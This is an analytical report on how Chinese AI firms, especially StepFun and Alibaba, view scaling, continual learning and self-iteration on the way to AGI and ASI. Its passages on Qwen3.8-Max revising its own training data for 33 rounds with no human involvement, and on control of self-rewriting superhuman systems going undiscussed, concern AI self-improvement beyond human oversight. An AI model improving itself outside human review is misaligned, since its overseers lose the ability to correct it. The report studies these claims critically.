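An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a smaller model writes out all of them and gets each one right 99% of the time. It solves the problem about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A larger model may be better at every step, but if it tries to reach the answer in three jumps and gets each one right 93% of the time, it succeeds only about 80% of the time (0.93³). The larger model could have a lower prediction error and still be worse at mathematics.

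His remedy was reinforcement learning. Rewarding right answers instead of resemblance to human text encourages the model to write out the steps that people leave out, and to check them.

The evidence for Zhang's account is limited. He had unusually good access to the experiments but didn't publish the curves, so outsiders can't rule out other causes, such as a poor mix of training data. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is consistent with his remedy, since reinforcement learning greatly improved its mathematics without making the model larger. This shows that reinforcement learning helps, but it doesn't show that increasing a model's size makes it worse.

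Earlier results from Google seem to conflict with Zhang's. In 2022 Google gave its PaLM models school mathematics problems, along with worked examples. The version with 8 billion parameters solved about 4% of the problems, and the one with 540 billion solved about 57%. This doesn't refute Zhang, because the worked examples showed the models how to write out every step, and his models also improved before they got worse. But it does suggest that the decline he saw depends on how a model is prompted and isn't true of large models in general.

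If Zhang is right, his observation counts against the claim that pretraining alone will produce AGI, but not against scaling in the wider sense of 2026, which already includes his remedy. He didn't think reinforcement learning on set problems would be enough for AGI either. He expected two more breakthroughs as important as GPT-4 within about two years, one in multimodal reasoning and the other in models that learn on their own.

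### From the roadmap to agents

By early 2025 Jiang was presenting agents as a use for what StepFun had already built. At the February event he said that an agent needs multimodal ability to understand its surroundings and slow thinking to solve complex problems. In May he still stressed that few Chinese companies covered as many kinds of data as StepFun.

Step 3, released that July, had 321 billion parameters, 38 billion of them active, and could read images. StepFun designed much of it to be cheap to run. All the attention heads in a layer shared one set of stored keys and values, to cut the time chips spend fetching them. StepFun also ran attention and the expert layers on separate groups of chips, because the two make different demands on the hardware. It reported up to 4,039 tokens per second per chip, compared with 2,324 for DeepSeek-V3 under the same conditions.

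StepFun's turn to agents and devices has changed what it builds. In December 2025 it released Step-GUI, which operates phone apps by looking at the screen, as DoNews noted. In July 2026 it released Step Edge, a set of models for phones and cars, with separate ones for general use, audio, operating screens and generating content, according to IT之家's *阶跃星辰端侧模型全家桶 Step Edge 登场，面向手机、汽车等终端场景* (2026). Separate models make sense on a phone, where memory is limited, but this is the opposite of combining everything in one model.

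StepFun's flagship doesn't clearly join understanding and generation either. Step 5 Preview takes in text and images, according to StepFun's *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026), but in the examples of visual work, it writes web pages and operates Blender, a 3D design program. Making pictures this way doesn't require the model to predict what a scene will look like. StepFun has therefore followed its roadmap through the second stage and has reached the third at least in speech. Its main releases no longer include world models, and Duan Nan, who had led its video generation work, left in June 2025 with some of the core team.

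StepFun has had more success with exploring, the second phase in Jiang's other account. In one demonstration, Step 5 Preview spent more than three hours turning a small circuit board into a wireless keyboard with voice input. It used a camera and the board's error messages to diagnose problems, and corrected its program. In another test, StepFun gave it 24 hours to speed up a piece of attention software on a single Nvidia H100 chip. After about 22 hours, its version reached 508 trillion operations per second, compared with 493 trillion for Claude Opus 5's.

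StepFun also asked the model to improve another model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, by choosing and revising its training data. The smaller model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 60%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is two problems, which is weak evidence about whether AI can improve AI.

The finished Step 5 came out on 1 December 2026 with the same basic design. It used 53% fewer output tokens per task than the preview on Artificial Analysis' tests, according to ifanr's *国产大模型再迎新进展！* (2026). Its overall score was 40, compared with 44 for the preview in September, but StepFun took the new score from the latest version of the index. Step 5 beat the preview on the separate coding and office-work tests where StepFun compared the two. It has 600 billion parameters, well below the trillion that Jiang called the basic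 threshold for AGI in 2024. That threshold is hard to take seriously as a measure of progress now that StepFun's best model is much smaller than Step-2.

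## Alibaba: three stages toward superintelligence

On 24 September 2025, Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, set out a route to artificial superintelligence (ASI) at Apsara, the company's annual cloud-computing conference in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has the full speech in English. Wu defined AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities and said AI would advance beyond it. He expected AGI to free people from 80% of routine work, and ASI to solve problems that people can't, in fields such as medicine, clean energy and interstellar travel.

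### Learning from people, then acting for them

Wu called the first stage the "emergence of intelligence". The internet had put nearly all human knowledge into digital form, and models trained on it became able to hold conversations, understand what people want and reason through several steps.

In the second stage, "autonomous action", a person sets a goal and AI breaks it into tasks, using tools to carry them out. Wu said AI had reached this stage by 2025, though agents still mostly handled short, standardised jobs. He expected them to do more as they got better at programming. An agent that can write programs can make tools it wasn't given. For example, if a factory manager asks which machines will break down next, the agent could write a program that looks for warning signs in the maintenance records.

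Wu went too far when he said that agents able to program on their own could "in theory solve infinitely complex problems". However well an agent writes code, it can't supply facts that nobody has collected, such as whether an untested drug works.

Wu also called better programming a necessary step toward AGI. Programming belongs to the second stage and the third ends with an early form of ASI, so AGI presumably arrives near the end of the second. He didn't say exactly where in the three stages he places AGI, or how anyone would recognise it.

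### What self-iteration requires

The third stage is "self-iteration", in which AI surpasses people. Wu said it requires self-learning and raw data from the real world. He used "self-learning" to mean both improving the training process and learning from use.

| Requirement | What Wu described | What he only asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Models know most of the world through human summaries, which leave things out. | With raw data, AI will find patterns beyond human understanding. |
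| Improving its own training | Models would build training infrastructure, optimise the supply of data and upgrade their architecture. | Models will gain this ability as they spread and take in more data. |
| Learning from use | Every interaction would adjust the model's parameters. | Enough rounds of action and feedback will carry AI past human ability. |

Most of Wu's argument was about raw data. He said AI had advanced fastest in mathematics, programming and content creation because people define the knowledge in these fields and express it in text. In other fields, he argued, models get second-hand information. A car company's chief executive plans next year's car from surveys and meetings, and an AI that sees only the surveys has the same limits. Wu thought an AI with all the underlying data from the vehicles could design a far better car.

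Another explanation for the fast progress in mathematics and programming is that a computer can often check the answer. Liang Wenfeng gave this reason when DeepSeek bet on both fields in 2024. If checking matters most, raw data alone will help less than Wu hopes. Data from a million cars would show how people drive the cars they own, but the company would still have to build and sell a new design to find out whether people wanted it.

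Wu also compared the change to one in self-driving cars, where engineers replaced hand-written rules with systems that learn directly from sensor data. This is good evidence that raw data can beat human summaries, but weaker evidence that raw data lets AI surpass people, because many of these systems learn largely from recordings of human drivers.

Self-learning is the less developed condition. Liang treated continual learning and self-iteration as separate steps, and knew of no working method for the first. Wu put both in one stage and mentioned no obstacle to either, such as the risk that new learning damages old knowledge. He also did not discuss how people would control a system that surpassed them and kept rewriting itself, saying only that Alibaba was optimistic about living alongside ASI.

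### Why Wu thinks AGI is certain

In the English transcript, Wu says that AGI "now appears inevitable". The Chinese wording in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (李, 2025) is stronger, describing AGI as a 确定性事件, an event that is certain to happen.

He argued that AI was advancing and spreading very quickly. Models had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of a PhD within a few years, and had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had adopted chatbots faster than any earlier technology. Token use was doubling every two or three months. The world had invested more than $400 billion in AI in a year and was projected to invest over $4 trillion in the next five years.

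Only the first part of this is evidence about what AI can do. Token use that doubles every two or three months grows 16-fold to 64-fold in a year, but it also rises when prices fall or when models write longer chains of thought. Investment makes AGI more likely by paying for chips and research, but it reflects what investors already believe, so it is weak evidence that they are right.

The evidence about ability is better, but Wu's own account of the third stage weakens it. If models have done so well in mathematics because people wrote the knowledge down, their olympiad results are a poor guide to fields where people haven't. To extend the trend to all human cognition, Wu needed a reason to expect similar progress in those fields, and he didn't give one. He also gave no date or test for AGI, so it would be hard to show that he was wrong.

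He claimed that larger models were necessary for ASI, but not that they would be enough. His route also needs new data and a new way of learning, along with enormous amounts of computing.

### The operating system and the computer

After describing the three stages, Wu predicted that large models would become the next operating system and that a "Super AI Cloud" would become the next computer.

Wu expected a model to sit between people, software and AI chips, much as an operating system such as Windows sits between programs and a computer's processor, disk and screen. A shopkeeper might ask the model to reorder whatever will sell out this week. In Wu's comparison, this request is like a program's source code, and the agent that the model creates to do the job is the software. The text the model is reading is its memory, and MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, is like the connections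 inside a personal computer.

In the transcript, Wu says that models "will replace today's OS". But in GMT8 Press' *Wu Yongming* (2025), he says he means that models will take over the position operating systems now hold between people and the digital world, not that they will replace Windows or Linux. The second version makes more sense, because a model still needs ordinary software to run the chips it uses.

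Wu admitted that the comparison didn't yet hold for memory. He said that sending requests to a remote model was like sharing one computer through terminals in the mainframe era, and that today's setup lacked long-term memory. He wanted future models to run on every kind of device, remember their users and update their own parameters.

Wu also expects this kind of computing to lead to the third stage. Once agents run a company's machines, orders and accounts, AI connects to "most real-world scenarios and data", which supplies the raw data and feedback that self-iteration needs. If companies keep their records away from the model, or use agents only to write reports, the model won't get that data. Wu's roadmap therefore depends on businesses adopting AI very widely before it surpasses people, while Liang's depends more on researchers' ideas.

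Alibaba's commitment to open models complicates this. Wu wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of AI, and by September 2025 people had downloaded its models more than 600 million times. But a company that runs a downloaded copy on its own machines doesn't have to send anything back to Alibaba, so millions of copies could learn from their users without improving the model Alibaba trains next. Alibaba could collect feedback much more easily from customers who use Qwen on its cloud.

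Wu thought the world might have only five or six of these huge cloud platforms, and that each person might one day rely on the equivalent of 100 AI chips running around the clock. A hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 70 kilowatts at full power, more than 80 times China's average electricity use per person, factories included. Chips would have to become far more efficient before most people could have that much computing.

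### How the goal grew

The 2024 Apsara conference was Wu's first since taking over, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). He told the audience that the world was still early in the change AGI would bring. He said generative AI's greatest promise was to take over the digital world and change the physical one, not to produce one or two new phone apps. He already expected AI chips to replace ordinary processors at the centre of computing. His case for building AI data centres therefore predates his roadmap to ASI.

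In February 2025 he told investors on an earnings call that pursuing AGI was Alibaba's primary aim in AI. He described AGI as AI with at least 80% of human abilities, and said it could affect around half of the world's economic output because wages make up about that much. By September, he was describing AGI as a stage on the way to ASI. He kept the 80% figure but applied it to routine work that people could hand over, which is an easier standard because a machine could do most routine office work while lacking many human abilities.

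According to zhangxinyue (2025), Wu listed the stages as the emergence of intelligence, AGI and ASI when he spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025. AGI had replaced autonomous action in the list, which supports the reading that Wu puts AGI in the second stage. He had said in September that autonomous action had begun, so if he meant the two lists to match, the world had already entered the AGI stage. He again presented the super AI cloud as the foundation.

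### Lin Junyang and the shortage of computing

Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, spoke at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. His talk, "Towards a Generalist Agent", presented Qwen's goal as a system that works with text, images and sound and can use tools on its own. This goal is close to Wu's second stage, but Lin was much more cautious than Wu about Alibaba's position.

In the panel discussion, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and considered that optimistic. He thought American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power and could devote much of it to next-generation research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers.

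Lin was talking about who would lead, so this doesn't contradict Wu's claim that AGI is certain. In Wu's roadmap, serving more customers brings in the data that leads to ASI, but Lin complained that it takes up the chips that researchers need. Both can be true, and which effect is larger depends on how useful the data turns out to be and how many chips Alibaba can get.

Lin agreed with Wu that AI would have to improve itself. He thought reinforcement learning was still at an early stage because nobody had given it enough computing power, which is an argument for more scaling. He also said that today's models often get worse as a conversation grows longer, whereas a system that learned from experience should get better. He left open whether self-improvement requires changing a model's parameters, while every feedback loop in Wu's speech adjusts them. Lin also raised a danger that Wu did not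 mention. He worried about what an AI might do, more than what it might say, if it starts acting without waiting for a human request.

### New leadership at Qwen

Lin announced on X in March 2026 that he was stepping down, without giving a reason. Press reports linked his departure to plans to divide the Qwen team into more specialised groups. That month Alibaba also gathered its AI businesses into a new division, Alibaba Token Hub, which Wu runs himself. The timing makes a connection plausible, but it doesn't show that Lin left over the reorganisation, let alone that he disagreed with Wu about AGI.

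About four weeks after creating Token Hub, Wu set up a group-wide technology committee and put himself in charge. Its members include Zhou Jingren, who had led Alibaba's model research. 新浪网's *阿里AI大集权，为什么是吴泳铭？* (2026) contrasts Wu's role with the approach at Tencent and ByteDance, which have put the researchers Yao Shunyu and Wu Yonghui in charge of AI. In June, Alibaba merged its main model unit with another laboratory to form Token Foundry.

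Alibaba took about half a year to announce Lin's successor. On the eve of the September 2026 Apsara conference, it confirmed that Liu Dayiheng headed the Qwen language-model project, according to *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026). Liu shared the main stage with Wu, and his plans closely matched Wu's. That may reflect the occasion as much as his own views, since Alibaba uses Apsara to present its products to customers.

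Liu gave Qwen two aims. The first, which he called "looking up at the stars", is greater intelligence and self-improvement, through the large Max models. The second, "keeping our feet on the ground", is low cost, so that businesses can afford to run many agents. *互联网电商AI云产业进展跟踪* (吴, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Flash cost a ninth as much to train as the earlier models Alibaba compared it with, and used a third as many active parameters. Cheaper models would relieve some of the shortage Lin described, because the same chips could serve more customers and leave more capacity for research.

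### Machine thinking in 2026

At the 2026 conference, Wu gave ASI much less prominence. 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) contrasts his 2025 message, that AGI was only a starting point, with his new one, that intelligence was becoming a commodity.

Wu now measured progress by the total amount of "machine thinking". He said it was less than 3% of all human thinking and would eventually exceed human thinking 1,000 times over. From 3%, that would be growth of about 33,000-fold, and machines would then do 99.9% of all thinking. The arithmetic is consistent because, in Alibaba's press release, Wu compares the volume of machine thinking with that of human thinking. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) misreports this as machines' share of total thinking growing tens of thousands of times, which is impossible because a 3% share can grow only 33-fold before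 it reaches 100%.

Alibaba hasn't explained how it counts thinking, and its 1,000-fold figure can't be converted into tokens, according to 版面之外's *阿里的蒸汽机时代* (2026). Even a precise count would be weak evidence of ASI, which depends on how well a machine thinks. Wu also expected quality, with millions of AI scientists in every specialised field, but the 1,000-fold figure doesn't measure it.

He was also more modest about what AI had achieved so far. He compared AI programming to the electric light of 1882, which mostly replaced oil lamps and candles, and said that the defining products of the new era hadn't yet appeared. He thought that replacing existing work couldn't by itself create a new era. This doesn't quite fit with the previous year's speech, in which relieving people of routine work was the whole purpose of AGI.

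ASI was still Wu's goal. 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026) reports him saying that the technical path to it was gradually becoming clear, almost exactly what he had said a year earlier. He also named autonomous action and self-iteration, the second and third stages of 2025, among the areas where AI kept making breakthroughs, so he was now describing self-iteration as already under way rather than as a future stage. But press accounts of the speech don't show him presenting the three stages again or repeating that AGI was certain.

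Alibaba's reason for connecting AI to the physical world also changed. In 2025, it expected raw data to take AI beyond human understanding. In 2026, Wu said that a clever brain wasn't enough, and that AI should understand sounds, images, expressions and movements so that people could interact with it more easily. Alibaba hasn't given up the larger ambition, since it also develops world models. Zheng Bo, a technology vice-president at Token Hub, predicted that within three years a single model would generate images, video and music and also understand the world. StepFun is working toward much the same goal on its own roadmap.

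The argument for the cloud changed least. On the August 2026 earnings call, Wu said that every way of making money from AI, from subscriptions to renting out chips, depended on AI data centres. He called AI cloud computing an asset-heavy business and said that Alibaba could gain market share quickly only by building more data centres. This argument doesn't depend on whether ASI arrives.

### The first attempts at self-iteration

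In its 2026 plan, Alibaba aims to reach ASI through larger models and what it calls recursive self-improvement. Qwen 4 was already in training in September, and Alibaba plans for Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times as many as Qwen 3.8. Wu said the aim was to complete longer and more complex tasks and move toward ASI.

Qwen3.8-Max improves itself through its training data, according to 锌产业's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026). It reads logs from internal tests and user feedback to find its weaknesses, then sets up a process for generating data, produces training examples, designs experiments and diagnoses what went wrong. The data goes to a small model first, and only data that works there is used to train the Max model. The system ran for more than a month and completed 33 useful rounds, about one a day.

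The updated Qwen3.8-Max scored 45 on Artificial Analysis' index, up from 40. According to 李's *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (2026), people took no part in the loop's 33 rounds. But Alibaba's announcement, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), attributes the higher score partly to other post-training techniques, so the loop itself could have contributed much less than five points.

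The same model also worked on the systems it runs on. It adapted the software for running Qwen3.8-Flash to a new Alibaba chip it hadn't seen before, and raised the amount of text each copy could process per second by 96%. In another experiment, it spent more than 60 hours designing a component that carries data within a chip, making the component 42% smaller with no loss of performance. These results are impressive, but they came from tasks where software can measure success.

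Wu's 2025 description of self-learning included better data, infrastructure and architectures. Qwen has now made progress on the first two. Its next architecture, which Alibaba tried in Qwen3.8-Flash, includes a mixture of attention methods that needs less compute, but Alibaba doesn't credit the model with designing it. The loop is also more cautious than the one in Wu's speech, because it collects feedback and tests it on a small model instead of letting every conversation change the parameters. This should make it harder for one malicious user to spoil the model, but it also means Qwen doesn't learn on the job as Liang's new employee does.

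The improvement is recursive only if a better model is also better at producing the next one. Alibaba could test this by giving the old and updated versions of Qwen3.8-Max the same weaknesses to fix in a third model, with the same computing power, and comparing how much each improved it. Its announcement describes only one run, which shows that Qwen can help to improve itself but not that the improvements build on one another.

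## Where the firms disagree about what scaling can achieve

None of the five firms has said that larger models will be enough for AGI. The table shows each firm's position on the three claims set out at the start.

| Firm | Sufficient? | Necessary? | No ceiling in sight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng said that AGI would also have to learn continually, and that nobody knew how to achieve this. | Implied. In July 2024 Liang gave AGI as the reason to prepare for larger models. | Yes. In May 2026 Liang said he saw no ceiling, even at the American level. |
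| Moonshot AI | No. In February 2024 Yang Zhilin said that two further problems, representing the world and generating data, were unsolved. | Yes. In February 2024 Yang called computing power a necessary condition. | Not stated |
| Zhipu AI | No. In January 2026 Tang Jie said that models still lacked adequate memory and continual learning. | Not stated | Not stated |
| StepFun | No. In 2025 Zhang Xiangyu said that even adding reinforcement learning on set problems would not be enough. | Yes. In July 2024 Jiang Daxin called a trillion parameters the "basic threshold" for AGI. | Not stated |
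| Alibaba | No. In September 2025 Eddie Wu said that ASI also needed raw data and self-learning. | Yes, for ASI. Wu said so in September 2025. | Not stated |

Only Liang has said outright that he sees no ceiling on what scaling can achieve. Tang said that scaling still raised the upper bound of intelligence, but that the gains were poor for the resources used. Yang has compared AGI to a climb that may have no summit, but he was describing the goal, not how far scaling can go. StepFun's answer on whether scaling is necessary is probably out of date, since its flagship model is now well below the threshold Jiang gave.

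### Is there a ceiling?

Li Guangmi, who moderated the panel at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, told the panellists that many people thought pretraining had already delivered 70% to 80% of its potential gains. ChinaTalk notes that he meant this figuratively. The share can't be measured, because the total potential gain is unknown.

A related weakness in Liang's claim is that DeepSeek would struggle to notice a limit at its current scale. Suppose the minimum loss in DeepMind's 2022 equation were 1.74 instead of 1.69. A developer with Chinchilla's computing budget could see a loss of 1.93 in either case. With twenty times the computing, it would expect 1.84 and get 1.86, a gap its engineers could easily blame on poor settings. With a thousand times the computing, it would expect 1.77 and get 1.81. Only a developer that had done the larger runs would have much chance of spotting the problem.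 Liang was also talking about intelligence, which is harder to measure than loss.

The larger American models do provide evidence, since a bigger model that is also better shows that the gains continued at least to that size. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, wrote that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". He knew the work directly, but he also had a product to promote. He credited better pretraining and post-training without saying how much of the improvement came from size. His remark therefore supports Liang on scaling in the wide sense, but it doesn't show what enlarging a model alone would achieve.

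There is a separate dispute about whether the gains from scaling justify the resources it requires. According to zhangxinyue (2025), Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, said in December 2025 that scaling was still worthwhile, citing Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind. A month later, Tang complained that adding more data brought too little improvement.

Both could be right, because the value of a better model depends on who is buying. Yao Shunyu, the Tencent researcher on the panel, gave the example of an employee who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks a day. A strong model can do eight or nine of them and a weaker one five or six. The employee doesn't know which ones the weaker model will get wrong, so checking its work takes extra effort. Many Americans therefore pay much more for the best model, while Yao thought customers in China were less willing to pay. Tang's poor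 returns may reflect the Chinese market as much as the scaling law.

### Does continual learning have to come first?

Liang expects only modest improvements until DeepSeek solves continual learning. His best argument is that a new employee learns things that nobody could write down for an AI.

Yao made the best case against this, although he wasn't talking about Liang. He said models for business customers were still improving with no sign of slowing, and that this hadn't taken much radical innovation because developers had kept enlarging the models and training them on real tasks. The updated Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash have since improved on earlier models without needing continual learning, which supports his view.

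Liang could reply that these are the modest improvements he predicted. He never said how large a gain would count as a breakthrough, so it's hard to prove him wrong. One test would be to give an agent an office job for two months, let it read all its old notes every morning, and check whether its work stops improving while a new employee's keeps getting better.

In the meantime, DeepSeek is looking to data labelling for other gains. In Momentum Works' translation, Liang says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data and that solving AI "at this stage" comes down to this work. He thinks the bottleneck is time, and that more money or chips wouldn't speed up the work.

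Moonshot's alternative in 2024 was to let a model read its whole history with a user. Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, told the summit that his team had internal models that could read several million tokens, and that even this might not be enough. He found the memory features of the time disappointing because they only recalled past events. He said that a model that keeps calling you by your name doesn't seem very smart. For *Context Rot* (2025), the software company Chroma tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Newer models may do better.

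Some researchers have made progress on the risk that new learning damages old knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and tested it on unrelated questions. When training could change all the parameters, the score on the unrelated questions fell by 89%. They also tried a model with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are used for each token, and trained only the slots used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. This model learned the facts just as well, and its score on the unrelated questions fell by only 11%.

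Reinforcement learning may help too. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that it caused less forgetting than training on worked examples when both methods reached the same level on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's probabilities on the new task. Reinforcement learning moves them less because the model practises on answers it already had some chance of giving. If this holds for the largest models, the five firms already have part of what continual learning needs.

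In both studies, though, the researchers chose what the model should learn. An agent in an office would have to decide for itself which remarks are worth remembering. Yao thought there were several kinds of self-learning, such as adapting to one user, getting to know a company's code, and mastering a new science, and that they had different problems.

He said one kind was already in use at Cursor, which makes programming software and retrains its model on user data every few hours. Cursor reported in September 2025 that its retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions for a programmer's next edit and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. This is learning from use, but programmers accept or reject each suggestion within seconds, and most office work doesn't provide such quick and clear feedback.

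### Can anyone forecast a missing method?

DeepSeek's researchers could predict a large model's error because they had measured smaller models trained in the same way. Nobody has such measurements for continual learning, because a method for it doesn't exist yet. Any roadmap that depends on it therefore rests, from that step on, on the hope that research will succeed, and nobody can use the scaling law to predict when that will happen.

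The AGI-Next panel had very different expectations:

- Tang was certain that a new paradigm would emerge in 2026.
- Lin thought it would take at least another year for a model's memory to feel like a real person's.
- Yao thought the first signs of self-learning had already appeared in 2025, and expected gradual change.

Tang gave two reasons for his confidence. University researchers used to have almost no chips while companies had ten thousand, but he thought the gap had narrowed to perhaps tenfold, so many more people could try new ideas. He also said that innovation tends to come when an industry has invested heavily and efficiency becomes the bottleneck. These are good reasons to expect more attempts, but they don't show that one will succeed in a particular year.

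### Vision and world models

World models are a step on StepFun's roadmap, and Tang wants models to combine sight, sound and touch. Liang thinks other things matter more than world models at this stage.

In Momentum Works' translation of the May meeting, an investor challenged Liang by pointing out that life evolved for billions of years before people began to speak, perhaps a hundred thousand years ago. The investor asked whether AI, which started with language, wouldn't eventually need a model of the physical world. Liang agreed that DeepSeek would probably end with embodied AI, but his reason was that people need physical labour. He didn't say that intelligence depends on having a body. The comparison with evolution is also weaker than it looks, because a language model can learn from what people have already written about the world, and early animals had nothing like that.

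Lin took a more practical view. He said Qwen's team added vision without hesitation because a programming agent has to see the screen. But he didn't expect vision to raise a model's intelligence much, and said adding it often made models "dumber". His team had only recently built a vision model roughly as capable as its 235-billion-parameter language model. He said models could see very fine details but still had trouble telling left from right.

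This is good evidence for Liang's side, since Lin had every reason to advertise the benefits of vision. However, Lin's example was a model that understands images, so it doesn't test Jiang's idea that a model would learn more if it also had to predict what a scene will look like next.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) also supports starting with language. In more than 100 controlled experiments, Junlin Han and colleagues varied the text used in pretraining and then trained the models on images. The models' ability to reason about images came mostly from text about code, mathematics and academic subjects, so a developer can build much of that ability before visual training begins. Their ability to perceive what was in an image depended more on the visual training.

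The best recent evidence for Jiang's side comes from video. In *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (2025), Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture of a maze and asked for a video of something moving through it to the exit. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Nobody had trained it specifically to solve mazes, so better video generation seems to bring some ability to plan. But allowing ten attempts makes the test lenient, and the result doesn't show that learning from video makes a model better at mathematics or programming.

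On this evidence, Liang's sequence looks sensible for a firm with few chips, but Jiang could still be right that a model can't fully understand the physical world without predicting it.

The founder of Alibaba Cloud said in July 2026 that the next foundation models need scientific data, another source of knowledge beyond text (Amanda Liang, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud founder*). This fits Eddie Wu's argument that human summaries leave too much out. But Lin pointed out that AI still can't transform drug development through computation alone, because somebody has to run physical experiments to test its ideas. He hoped AI would eventually direct robots to run them.

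### Do better architectures replace scale?

Tang comes closest to treating new methods as a substitute for scale, since he wants the same gains in intelligence for less investment. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba mostly use efficiency gains to make larger models affordable. Alibaba, for example, tested its next architecture in the cheap Qwen3.8-Flash and is using that architecture for the much larger Qwen 4.

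The reducible error on a scaling curve can be written as:

R = k / C^a

Here C is computing, k sets how high the curve starts, and a sets how quickly the error falls. In DeepMind's equation, a is about 0.154. Most improvements lower k, so they reduce the computing needed by the same factor at every size. But cutting the error further by a given percentage still requires multiplying the computing by as much as before.

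An architecture that raised a would be much more valuable. Suppose a new design had an a of 0.18 and initially performed as well as the old one. After a thousandfold increase in computing, the old design would need about 3.2 times as much computing as the new one to match it, and after a millionfold increase, about ten times as much. A developer would have even more reason to buy chips, because each increase in computing would bring a larger gain.

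Architectures like this seem to be rare. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured how several well-known improvements behaved as models grew. Most had little effect on the slope. The exception was the move from LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, to transformers. This change accounted for most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 that the researchers could explain.

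In his talk at AGI-Next, Yang said that transformers beat LSTMs mainly on long inputs, and presented Kimi Linear, an experimental Moonshot architecture with a kind of attention that needs less computing. According to ChinaTalk's summary, Kimi Linear was 6 to 10 times as fast as full attention and did better on long tasks. Moonshot is therefore looking for improvements on long inputs, where transformers made the last big one. But a model that runs faster doesn't necessarily learn more from extra computing. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain for K3 is a single figure, so it doesn't show whether the advantage grows with scale either.

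Architectures have also changed less than Lin expected. In 2021, Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still be transformers in three years, the time it took to produce a chip. He didn't dare promise that they would. Five years later, he told the panel that models were still transformers and that he deeply regretted not pushing the team harder.

### Has self-iteration begun?

Liang puts self-iteration after continual learning, although he thinks AI already helps people at DeepSeek build the next model. In 2025, Eddie Wu made it the last of his three stages, but a year later he described it as already under way. Yao told the panel that Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project.

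Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Yao divides an AI system into the model and the code around it, such as the code that lets people use the model as an agent. When Claude writes that code, the product improves, but the model may stay the same. Liang's singularity requires a model that can do the research for its successor.

Liang and Lin disagree more directly about what such a model needs. Lin thought an automated AI researcher might not need much self-learning, because training models could become a standardised job. In Geopolitechs' translation, he added that understanding the user matters more. Qwen3.8-Max's 33 rounds of self-improvement later in 2026 support Lin, since the model found weaknesses and ran experiments without learning continually in Liang's sense. But improving training data to fix known weaknesses is easier than inventing a new way to learn, and Liang's order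 could still be right for that harder research.

They also differ on whether AI has good enough judgment, or "taste", to choose research directions. Liang said AI didn't lack taste. Yang told the summit that future models would need more of it. He also said intelligence isn't like electricity, because tokens from different models aren't interchangeable. If he is right, a million AIs that are mediocre researchers can't replace a few that are excellent. Eddie Wu had called tokens the electricity of the future a few months earlier.

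The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI makes one part of the work s times as fast, and that part used to take a fraction f of the total time, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

For example, if programming takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Similarly, in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, sped up an important piece of Gemini's training software by 23%, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

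People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the result is a poor guide to what they can do now. It's still a reason to check Liang's statement that AI is already helping DeepSeek against measurements.

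Chips may limit the acceleration as well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing with research labour, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour and computing matter equally, research output can be written as:

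Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is research labour, including work done by AI, and K is computing for experiments. In one version of the analysis, σ was about 2.6. With that value, ten times as much labour and the same number of chips would give about 4.6 times the output. In another version, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on frontier models, σ was close to zero. The extra labour would add almost nothing, because the researchers would be waiting for chips. The data came from only four companies, so it's hard to know which estimate to trust.

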